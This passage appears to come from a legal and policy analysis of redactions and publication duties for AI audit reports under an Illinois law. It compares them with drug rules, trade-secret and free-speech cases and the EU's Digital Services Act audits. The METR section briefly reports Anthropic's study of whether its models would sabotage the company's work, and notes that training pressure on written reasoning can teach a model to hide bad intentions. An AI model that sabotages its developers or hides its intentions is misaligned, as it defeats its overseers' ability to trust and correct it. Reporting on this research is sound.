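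A similar review of AI audit reports would need far fewer people. The average drug application in the first year ran to about 24,000 published pages, while an AI audit report might have a hundred, and Illinois will receive only a handful each year. A lack of expertise is the bigger obstacle. The medicines agency had already evaluated each drug before it judged the redactions. The Illinois emergency management agency doesn't evaluate AI models, so it would have to hire or borrow people who can tell a valuable training method from a common one.

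Review before publication is also hard to fit into a 30-day deadline. The medicines agency contacts companies six months before they have to submit their proposed redactions. Illinois could avoid the wait by letting the developer publish on day 30 with its own redactions, which an official would review afterward. The developer would have to restore any passage the official thought it should not have removed. Readers would get most of the report on time, and a slow reviewer would delay only the disputed passages.

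### METR's opinion of Anthropic's redactions

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two of Anthropic's models, would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against human interests. The report describes itself as practice for obligations Anthropic might later take on under its own safety policy. Anthropic published it in October 2025 with an internal review and an outside review by METR.

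METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of how an outsider can check redactions. METR had both the full report and the redacted version. It also saw a draft of the internal review, unredacted samples from Anthropic's tests of the models' behavior, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. Anthropic answered METR's written questions, and METR interviewed one employee to check the answers.

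Anthropic asked METR to judge the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR considered the redactions relatively small and, on balance, justified. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Without that check, readers of a redacted document can't know whether the company has also made unmarked deletions.

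METR got Anthropic to improve one redaction. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR asked for a summary of the missing material. The final version discloses that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts gains from better training methods, and adds some details about how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4. METR agreed that the estimate itself could stay private. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence METR relied on but can't check it, and METR couldn't directly verify the estimate either.

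The redactions METR approved might still be unlawful in Illinois. METR accepted "commercially-sensitive" information as a valid category and weighed the company's interests against the public's. The Illinois Act allows a redaction only if it is necessary and is based on a trade secret or another listed ground. An auditor who used METR's criteria might approve redactions that a court would reject.

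Checking redactions also can't catch errors in what the developer wrote. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could report this correction but could not publish Anthropic's answers to its questions.

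In 2026, METR read another unredacted report, Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the March 3 version and follows an earlier review of the February 11 version. METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That later review covers a separate Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research. In its post about the later review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public report and promised a further review if any changes materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could publish a version that differs from the one the reviewer endorsed.

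In November 2026, Anthropic redacted METR's report on AI research at the company much more heavily. METR could disclose this, but it couldn't make Anthropic publish the missing evidence. An outside opinion gives a developer a reason to limit its redactions only if the developer minds a bad review.

Illinois could have both kinds of protection with little extra work. After the developer prepares the public version, the auditor could compare it with the original, confirm that the developer has marked every removal, and identify any that affect the findings. This might take a day or two for a hundred-page report. The Act doesn't require this check, but it doesn't prevent a developer from agreeing to it.

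### When the developer approves the review

A reviewer can't warn readers about excessive redactions if the developer can block the warning. Anthropic checked METR's 2025 review before publication under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. METR considered this reasonable because the company had shared sensitive material. Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the review. But METR had only "an informal understanding" that Anthropic would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. That worked with a cooperative company and a favorable review, but it might not have protected METR if the review had found a serious danger shortly before a product launch.

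OpenAI has reviewed METR's work before publication too. Sato, who works at METR, wrote in an online comment that the public version of one report omitted some material as a result, including details about the assurances METR had asked for, some longer extracts of a model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and defended the review as reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as "a robust formal oversight artifact".

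That defense wouldn't work for an audit required by law, because such an audit is formal oversight. Anthropic has since given up its right of approval over its more trusted evaluators, though it can still require redactions. An Illinois auditor's position will depend on the contract. Suppose the auditor wants to publish this sentence: "The developer removed evidence on which our main finding depends." The clauses in the table are invented.

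| Clause in the contract | Can the auditor publish the sentence? |
|---|---|
| The auditor may publish nothing without the developer's approval. | Only if the developer agrees |
| The developer has 14 days to remove confidential information from anything the auditor publishes. | Probably, unless the developer claims that the removal itself is confidential |
| The same, but the auditor may always disclose that removals occurred and whether its findings depend on them. | Yes |

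Under the Illinois Act, confidentiality requirements for auditors must protect commercial secrets, security or public safety. A clause that stopped an auditor from publishing the sentence in the table would protect none of these, so an auditor could argue that the Act doesn't authorize it. But the Act doesn't forbid the clause either, and a company is free to choose an auditor who will agree to it.

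The contract might also stop the auditor from privately telling the attorney general about an excessive redaction. The Act's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer and probably not an outside firm. The federal bill is better on this point, since it requires IVOs' confidentiality terms to be "narrowly tailored" and lets an IVO report violations to the authorities. An auditor in Illinois would have to ask for a similar exception before starting work, when neither side knows whether there will be anything to report.

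## Can the law force out what a company calls a trade secret?

A developer that loses an argument over a redaction could then argue that the disclosure law is unconstitutional because the state is taking its property or forcing it to speak. The Illinois Act is fairly safe from the property objection because developers can redact trade secrets, but the outcome of the speech objection is harder to predict. No court appears to have ruled on either objection to the Act, so the best guidance comes from cases about pesticides, cigarettes, greenhouse gases and AI training data.

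### Pesticides, cigarettes and the right to compensation

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. To get the federal registration it needed to sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data that had cost more than $23 million to produce. Monsanto sued after Congress let the agency publish much of this data and use it to assess competitors' applications.

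The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data.

| Date of submission | Promise in the law | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 30, 1978 | Limited protection, with disclosure of safety data announced in advance | No |

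After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell a product. Even for the data from the middle period, it could claim compensation but could not stop the agency from publishing.

In a footnote to the opinion, the Court explained that disclosure may take a trade secret if it helps a competitor improve its own technology. But if customers stop buying a product because the disclosed data show harmful side effects, the lost profit is not a taking, because the product has become less valuable to buyers. By the same reasoning, a developer that lost a hospital contract because its audit report described skipped safety tests would have no takings claim for the lost contract.

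Massachusetts went further than Congress had with pesticides. A 1996 law required cigarette makers to list the ingredients added to each brand, in order of weight, and let the state publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston blocked the law, though the judges in the majority did not all agree on why. In the lead opinion, Judge Torruella stressed that the companies had guarded their recipes for decades, that publication would destroy the recipes' value, and that the health benefits were uncertain. He rejected the state's argument that the companies had accepted disclosure by choosing to sell in Massachusetts, because they would get nothing in return except continued permission to sell a legal product.

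Neither case gives a developer much of a takings claim in Illinois. The developer keeps its trade secrets, and if a court decides that a passage never was one, there is usually no property to take. The main gap is confidential business information, which a developer cannot redact just because it is confidential. The Supreme Court called such information property in *Carpenter v. United States*, a 1987 fraud case. A developer could argue that it is also property under takings law, but the Monsanto footnote suggests that the developer would still have to show how a competitor could use the passage.

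Monsanto's case also shows why lawmakers should be careful about promising confidentiality. Suppose a developer voluntarily gave the state a full report in 2029, relying on the Illinois General Assembly's freedom-of-information exemption for such reports, and lawmakers repealed the exemption in 2031 so the state could release the report. The developer could argue that it was in the same position as Monsanto in the 1970s. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by stating in the original law that reports would be published later.

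A law with no exception for trade secrets would be much riskier. The state would say that developers had fair warning, as Monsanto did after 1978. The developers would answer that they, like the cigarette makers, were getting nothing in return. The Supreme Court strengthened their answer in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) when it refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special government benefit. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished Monsanto's case by noting that raisins, unlike the pesticides in that case, are not dangerous.

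A frontier model is probably closer to a pesticide, at least to lawmakers who worry that it could help kill more than 50 people. But Illinois does not license models. It requires developers to file a statement and pay a fee, which makes it much harder to argue that they traded their secrets for a privilege. A state that wanted to publish training methods would be legally safer if it licensed the models, applied the rule only to new information, and offered compensation.

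Some courts may be more favorable to the state. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected drug companies' challenge to an Oregon law on drug prices. The law lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. But the companies had challenged the law as a whole, and a company that objected to the release of a particular secret might have a stronger case.

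### Facts, opinions and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak or to silence them, and companies can rely on it too. The outcome of a case often depends on which of three tests the court applies.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients would pay no fee if they lost, without saying that they would still owe some costs. The Supreme Court let the state require disclosures in advertising if they were "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Lawfare's *Social Media Transparency Rules, Zauderer Standard Head to Supreme Court* reports that courts disagree about whether the test applies outside advertising.

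Other rules on commercial speech usually face intermediate scrutiny. The state must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance it without going much further than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and few disclosure laws survive it.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to part of a California social media law. The law required large platforms to report to the state twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. In the opinion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024), the court accepted that a platform's existing policies may be commercial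 speech, but distinguished them from the platform's "opinions about and reasons for those policies". X did not appeal the duty to post its terms of service, so that duty stayed in force, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024).

The same court used a similar distinction on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. The other requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years.

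| Required disclosure | Test | Likely constitutional? |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | Yes |
| Emissions of suppliers, customers and others | Strict scrutiny | No |
| Climate-related financial risks and the company's response | Strict scrutiny | No |

WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's view that emissions figures "function like product warnings in capital markets". The figures are facts about the company's own operations that investors can use. The risk reports were different because they would require a company to predict future legislation and lawsuits and judge how climate change should affect its strategy, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains.

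The decision covers only whether to block the laws while the case continues. The lower court still has to decide whether the rules on a company's own emissions can survive without the rest of that law. The judges split two to one. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), Judge Bennett would have blocked all the emissions reporting, because he thought that information did not become commercial speech just because it was useful to investors. The majority did not decide whether Zauderer's easier test applied, although the lower court had used it for the emissions data in 2025.

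### Is an auditor's verdict a fact?

An audit report contains both facts and judgments. It might record that a company promised a quarterly review and did not hold one, which is about as factual as an emissions figure. It must also state whether the company "substantially complied", and two competent auditors could disagree about that.

| Part of the report | Nearest comparison | Likely view of a court |
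|---|---|---|
| Names, methods and documents reviewed | Emissions from the company's own operations | Factual |
| A specific missed review | Emissions from the company's own operations | Factual, unless the developer disputes what it promised |
| Verdict on substantial compliance | A financial auditor's opinion | Uncertain, but based on past conduct and a stated standard |
| Whether senior staff have real power over safety | Partly the climate-risk reports | Uncertain, because it requires more judgment |
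| Recommendations for improvement | Partly the climate-risk reports | Vulnerable, because they concern what the company should do |
| In the federal bill, an IVO's verdict that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The climate-risk reports | Most vulnerable, because it requires predictions and value judgments |

The verdict on compliance is easier to defend as an uncontroversial fact than the climate-risk reports are, because it concerns what the company did, measured largely against a framework the company wrote itself. An auditor can reach that verdict without taking a position on whether advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The adequacy assessments in the federal FRONTIER bill would give the public more information about danger, but they would be harder to defend as uncontroversial facts.

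A scientific dispute can make even a short statement controversial. California requires cancer warnings on many products, including foods that contain acrylamide, a chemical that can form during frying and baking. *This Blog Post May Cause Cancer In California* (Broggi, 2022) explains that the Ninth Circuit blocked the warning for those foods because scientists disagreed about whether acrylamide causes cancer in people. If Illinois required developers to publish a warning that their models could cause mass deaths, they could readily compare it to the acrylamide warning, but the Act requires nothing like that.

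Illinois is outside the Ninth Circuit, though, so a federal court there would look first to Seventh Circuit decisions. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit struck down an Illinois law that made shops put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. The court considered the state's definition of "sexually explicit" much more a matter of opinion than whether a product contains a certain chemical. A developer could say the same of "substantial" compliance. Illinois could reply that an auditor, unlike a sticker, gives reasons and evidence for the judgment. That reply is weaker if the developer has redacted the evidence.

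The developer could also deny that the report is commercial speech. In the climate case, the Chamber of Commerce argued that a report on a company's website has no connection to a particular sale, according to Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). The majority found enough of a connection in investors' decisions. Illinois could also point to investors, and to customers such as hospitals that need to know how carefully a supplier tests its models. But Illinois's main purpose is to protect people who may never buy anything from a developer, and that purpose, though a serious public interest, does little to show that the speech is commercial.

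If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, Illinois would also need evidence that publication helps. The majority in the climate case credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting. It rejected California's separate argument that the law prevented misleading claims, because the record did not support it. No comparable study of published AI audits can exist yet. Illinois could rely on the research into workplace press releases and drinking-water reports, but its lawyers would have to persuade a judge that AI developers react similarly.

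### Making the developer publish its critic

Illinois requires the developer to publish outside criticism on its own website. In 1986, the Supreme Court rejected a similar requirement, a California order that the utility Pacific Gas and Electric include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. In the closest case involving websites, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2014 that regulators could not make companies say on their own sites that their products had not been found "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that fund armed groups in central Africa. The court objected that the phrase made companies admit moral responsibility for a war.

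An audit report is less troubling than the newsletter in some ways. Readers can see that an auditor wrote it, and the Act lets the developer post a reply beside it. The report concerns the developer's own conduct, whereas the newsletter gave space to a group with its own political agenda. Public companies have also published auditors' opinions on their accounts for decades. But courts are somewhat more lenient toward securities rules, and the climate laws did not get that leniency because they also covered private companies, according to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2025). The Illinois Act covers private companies too.

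A developer challenging the law may have a better case against the high-level summary than against the report, because it has to write the summary itself. It must summarize any material deviation the auditor found, even if it disputes the finding. It can limit this problem by attributing the finding to the auditor and explaining its disagreement.

State publication of the report would remove much of the speech objection, but only if the developer did not have to write it. X and the other platforms in the 2024 case had to submit their reports to the state, but the law still failed because they had to describe their policies in terms the state had chosen. With an audit, the auditor could write both documents and the state could post them. The developer would have to give the auditor access and pay for the audit, but would not have to say anything to the public.

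Having the state, rather than the developer, publish the report would not answer the property objection, because the government wanted to disclose the information in both Monsanto's case and the cigarette case. The report would therefore still need redactions. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general will both hold the redacted report, so if a court struck down only the developer's duty to publish on its website, either office could probably post its copy.

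### xAI's lawsuit over training data

The closest AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as the sources and owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) lists exemptions for certain security, aviation and defense systems. None covers trade secrets, so AB 2013 is much more exposed to a property claim than the Illinois Act.

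xAI sued California in December 2025 over a state law on sharing AI training data. It claimed that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague for companies to know what they had to publish. In January, xAI asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued, saying the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

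Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in early March. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but said xAI had not shown what was special about its own. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which probably didn't help xAI's case.

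California could still lose the case. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end. That was not enough for an order blocking the law, but xAI could return with specific evidence about its datasets. Giving that evidence is awkward for a company that wants to keep its datasets secret, although a judge can read it in private.

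xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported California on the speech claim in July. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments should have substantial room to require accurate information about commercial products. A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on November 18, nine days after the climate decision, and has yet to rule. The judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions on climate and drug prices, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Even if xAI loses, the main case will continue.

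A win for California would give Illinois only limited help, because the size and source of a dataset are more clearly factual than an auditor's opinion of a company's controls. An xAI win on the speech claim would matter more in Illinois than one on the property claim.

A developer might not have to wait for its first audit before suing Illinois. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that Bernal let xAI's case go ahead partly because California would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. Illinois would probably not rule that out either. But a judge might prefer to see a report before deciding whether its contents are controversial. OpenAI and Anthropic would be awkward plaintiffs after supporting the bill, so a trade group or another developer seems more likely to sue. A successful challenge might remove only part of the law, such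 as the auditor's recommendations, because Illinois courts generally keep the valid parts of an Act that can work on their own.

### How the European Union treats the same conflict

The EU settles more of this question through legislation. The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive does not affect EU or national rules that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to officials. An EU lawmaker could therefore require publication of an audit report without first amending the directive. The law would still have to respect the rights to property and to run a business in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a court would ask whether the disclosure was proportionate. The directive also protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity, if they acted to protect the general public interest.

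The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, much like the California requirement xAI is fighting. Article 78 of the Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they learn in that work, including source code. The authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary. The article would make it hard for the AI Office to publish a company's full safety report on its own initiative, but it does not stop the company from publishing the report or lawmakers from requiring it to.

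Companies that want EU bodies to keep their documents secret must explain why in detail. PTC Therapeutics had submitted a clinical study report on a drug for a muscle-wasting disease to the European Medicines Agency. After an access request, the agency decided to release the report with some redactions. PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential, but in 2020 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against it. The agency did not have to presume the report was confidential, and PTC had not shown how releasing particular passages would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests. The risk of harm had to be reasonably foreseeable, not merely hypothetical.

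That judgment concerns requests for documents that EU institutions hold, so it would not directly govern a duty on developers to publish. Its standard would still be useful for AI audit reports. A developer that wanted to remove a test result would have to explain how a competitor could use it and why that was likely. Bernal asked xAI for similar detail when he applied American property law.

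## Do published audit reports tell the public anything?

If the Illinois duty survives in court, its value will depend on what auditors write and whether anyone can use it. The best evidence so far comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), under which the largest online platforms, including social media and shopping sites, have published outside audits every year since late 2024. Readers have learned some specific facts about how platforms handle complaints and review their own risks, but much less about whether the platforms are safe. Nobody can clearly trace a fine to a published audit finding.

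### How the European audits work

The audit duty covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 37 and 42 of the DSA set out the process:

1. At least once a year, the platform hires an independent auditor to check its compliance with the DSA. Its duties include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content.
2. The auditor grades each duty "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) asks for high but not absolute confidence in each grade. "Positive with comments" still means that the platform complied.
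3. The auditor gives an overall opinion and, unless it is positive, recommends specific measures and a timetable.
4. The platform has a month to reply in an "audit implementation report". If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken.
5. The platform sends both documents to the Commission and its national regulator without undue delay. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report, along with its own risk assessment.

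The auditor must also describe its methods, declare its interests and list the third parties it consulted, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms remove confidential information about themselves or their users, as well as anything that would create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. They must send regulators the complete report and their reasons for each removal. European platforms can therefore remove more than Illinois developers, who cannot rely on confidentiality alone, but European regulators can compare the public report with the complete one. The DSA doesn't require platforms to publish their reasons, so the public may get less explanation of the gaps than in Illinois.

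As in Illinois, the deadline for publishing an audit report runs from when the company receives it. The European Commission notes that each platform's publication date therefore depends on when its auditor delivers the report. But the European rules leave no gaps between the periods audited, because each period must start no later than the end of the previous one. X's second audit covered August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025. The report came out in late November 2025, when the oldest conduct it covered was 15 months old.

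### The results since 2024

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of reports. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in how people judge the audit system.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Individual duties graded positive | 72% | 79% |
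| Individual duties graded positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties graded negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion is close to useless because a single negative grade makes it negative, so a service that fails one minor duty gets the same overall grade as one that fails twenty. In its reply to the 2025 audits, Google pointed out that its five services had complied with 331 of 352 duties, or 94 percent. Illinois could have the opposite problem, because a verdict of "substantially complied" would not help readers tell developers apart if nearly all of them received it.

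The grades for individual duties are more useful. KPMG found that 43 percent of the 2025 reports had a negative grade for the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about content they had reported and how to appeal. That suggests an industry-wide problem, which nobody could have seen from one company's report.

The fall in negative grades is harder to interpret. The three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they appear to exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Some of the improvement could come from auditors withholding grades that would have been bad. Comparisons between services can also mislead. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative grade in 2024 but had the highest share of negative grades in 2025. Its auditor had graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each grade to every duty in the article, so one bad grade could count several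 times.

Two services, Temu and XNXX, had published no audit report by December 2025. Outsiders could notice this because the EU names the services it covers, whereas a missing report under New York City's hiring-tool law proved almost nothing.

The third round began to appear in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand. The outlet that published their article has built a searchable library of the documents. Scott and Jahangir also found that the reports were getting harder to compare over time because Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram, which cut the page count by 45 percent, and several companies changed how they score risks. Liberties, a civil-liberties group, compared the first two rounds of risk assessments and found no meaningful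 change in how companies dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

The audit reports have become easier to navigate. KPMG reports that in 2025 most auditors included a table grading compliance with each duty, which few had done the year before. The table in the YouTube report that Google (2024) published had two categories, full and partial compliance. The table in its later app store report (Google, 2025) also had categories for outright failure and for failures Google had already fixed. Readers can now see whether a problem was still open when the auditor finished.

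### Where the auditors stayed silent

Researchers complain mainly about judgments the auditors never made, and these gaps matter more than the redactions in the reports. Google labels its public reports "Non-Confidential Version", so readers can tell that a fuller one may exist, but there appears to be no public count of how much the platforms have removed.

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert (2025) explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that their industry group advised auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission was already investigating. The stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

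Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists 14 provisions that EY skipped for Facebook and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok, and finds no basis in the DSA for skipping them. If the evidence is sensitive, the platform can redact the published report, but the auditor still has to do the audit. The practice continued in 2026, when Deloitte left seven areas out of its audit of the online shop Shein because of open investigations.

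Illinois could face the same problem. If the attorney general were investigating a developer's safety tests, its auditor might decline to judge those tests, and readers would learn little about the area that most worried officials. The Act requires a verdict on compliance but doesn't address this situation. Lawmakers could fix this by stating that an open investigation is no reason to withhold a conclusion.

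Auditors also avoided interpreting the law. The DSA requires platforms to do many things "promptly" or "without undue delay", and EY's contract with Meta let Meta decide how long was too long. EY usually repeated the legal text and added Meta's definition where it had one. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called a definition inadequate. Readers know about this arrangement only because European rules require the contract to be attached to the audit report.

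The definitions were among the most useful information in the reports. For certain complaints, Facebook defines "without undue delay" as within 72 hours. A user who breaks the rules seven times in a year can face a 24-hour restriction, which Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient. Meta might never have volunteered these numbers, but researchers can now compare them with other platforms' and argue that the standards are too weak.

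In its YouTube report, EY was even more cautious about the algorithms that choose what people see. It gave no assurance on their "design, operation, and monitoring", although they are a major source of the risks YouTube has to assess. An AI auditor could similarly confirm that a developer had documented its safety tests without giving an opinion on whether the safeguards worked, and that might be enough for a compliance audit.

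### What two audits revealed about X

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry's advice. The Commission had been investigating X's handling of systemic risks since December 2023, but FTI graded it negatively anyway. The report, X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), is more than 230 pages long.

FTI found that X had not properly analyzed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but did not produce it. FTI also criticized X's assessment of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", its policy of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risks.

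| Question about X | What a reader of the 2024 audit learns |
|---|---|
| Did it assess its risks as the law requires? | No, and FTI identified the gaps |
| Did it keep the supporting documents? | FTI could not verify this |
| Did its algorithm spread illegal content? | Little, because FTI mainly examined X's procedures |
| Did it assess its risks worse than Facebook did? | Unclear, because EY gave no conclusion on Facebook |

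X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. In its published reply, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. These reasons may be weak, as Albert argues, but readers can at least judge them.

X then hired a different auditor, BDO, and published its 86-page report (X, 2025). BDO gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating and only positive grades elsewhere, some with comments. One comment came without a recommendation, so X had nothing to carry out. Reading both reports shows that the auditor changed and that the worst findings disappeared without an explanation of whether X had fixed anything. A reader who compared only the number of negative grades would miss this and think that X had improved dramatically.

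Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and some EU laws require them to do so periodically. A change can also lead to tougher findings. KPMG audited AliExpress in the first round, but by 2026 the auditor was FTI. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", while FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its safeguards worked well enough against dangerous, illegal or possibly fake goods. Because both documents are public, a shopper or journalist can see the disagreement.

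### Did the findings lead to action?

By early December 2026, the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings of violations and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million. None of these fines is good evidence that published audits lead to enforcement.

The Commission opened its investigation of X almost a year before the first audit was public. It later fined X over its blue checkmarks, advertising archive and researchers' access to data. FTI's most memorable criticisms concerned X's systemic-risk duties, which the Commission was still investigating when it issued the fine. Alaphilippe (2026) found in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission had relied on X's internal documents and evidence from civil-society groups. Five months before its fine, Temu had not published an audit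 report. AliExpress's first auditor gave no conclusion on the company's systemic risks because the Commission was already investigating them.

Audits may still help regulators in ways that outsiders cannot see. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission presumes the evidence it collects should stay confidential. It did not even publish its decision on X, which became public when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. An official could have used an audit report to decide which documents to demand without anyone outside knowing.

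The Commission has also been reluctant to release the risk assessments that audits examine. In 2024, someone complained to the European Ombudsman after the Commission refused access to a platform's 2023 assessment (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* identifies the platform as X. The Ombudsman said the Commission could withhold only information that could reasonably be considered sensitive, and recommended that it assess the document for release. The Commission did not follow the recommendation. Giving a regulator the complete version therefore does not guarantee that the public will see more of it.

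The clearest recent change in a platform's behavior also followed an investigation. Meta agreed to let Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The European Commission had provisionally found in October 2025 that Meta might be breaking the law, and Meta risked a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual revenue. EY's first audit of Facebook had not assessed Meta's duty to provide an easy way to report content.

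In at least one case, bad findings have had less effect without that kind of pressure. FTI found two years in a row that Pornhub was failing to protect minors, and the company still refused to verify ages across its site. Companies have fixed some smaller problems that auditors found. But they were also learning to comply with a new law during those years, so it is hard to tell how much the audits contributed, let alone their publication.

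The Commission seems to consider audits useful for checking whether companies keep their promises. In October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to correct some of its violations and required an outside audit of how Temu carries it out, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. This is easier for an auditor than judging systemic risk, because the plan specifies what Temu has to do.

### What investors learned from longer audit reports

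US regulators tried to make the audits of company accounts more informative. For decades, the public part of these audits was little more than a standard pass-or-fail paragraph. Since 2019, auditors of large listed companies have also had to describe "critical audit matters", the parts of the audit that required especially difficult, subjective or complex judgment. They must explain why each matter was difficult and how they dealt with it.

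Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023), in *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, found no evidence that investors reacted on average to the critical audit matters sections of audit reports. But companies changed the footnotes in their accounts that the auditors had discussed, perhaps because managers expected closer attention to them. A disclosure can therefore affect a company even if investors don't react to it.

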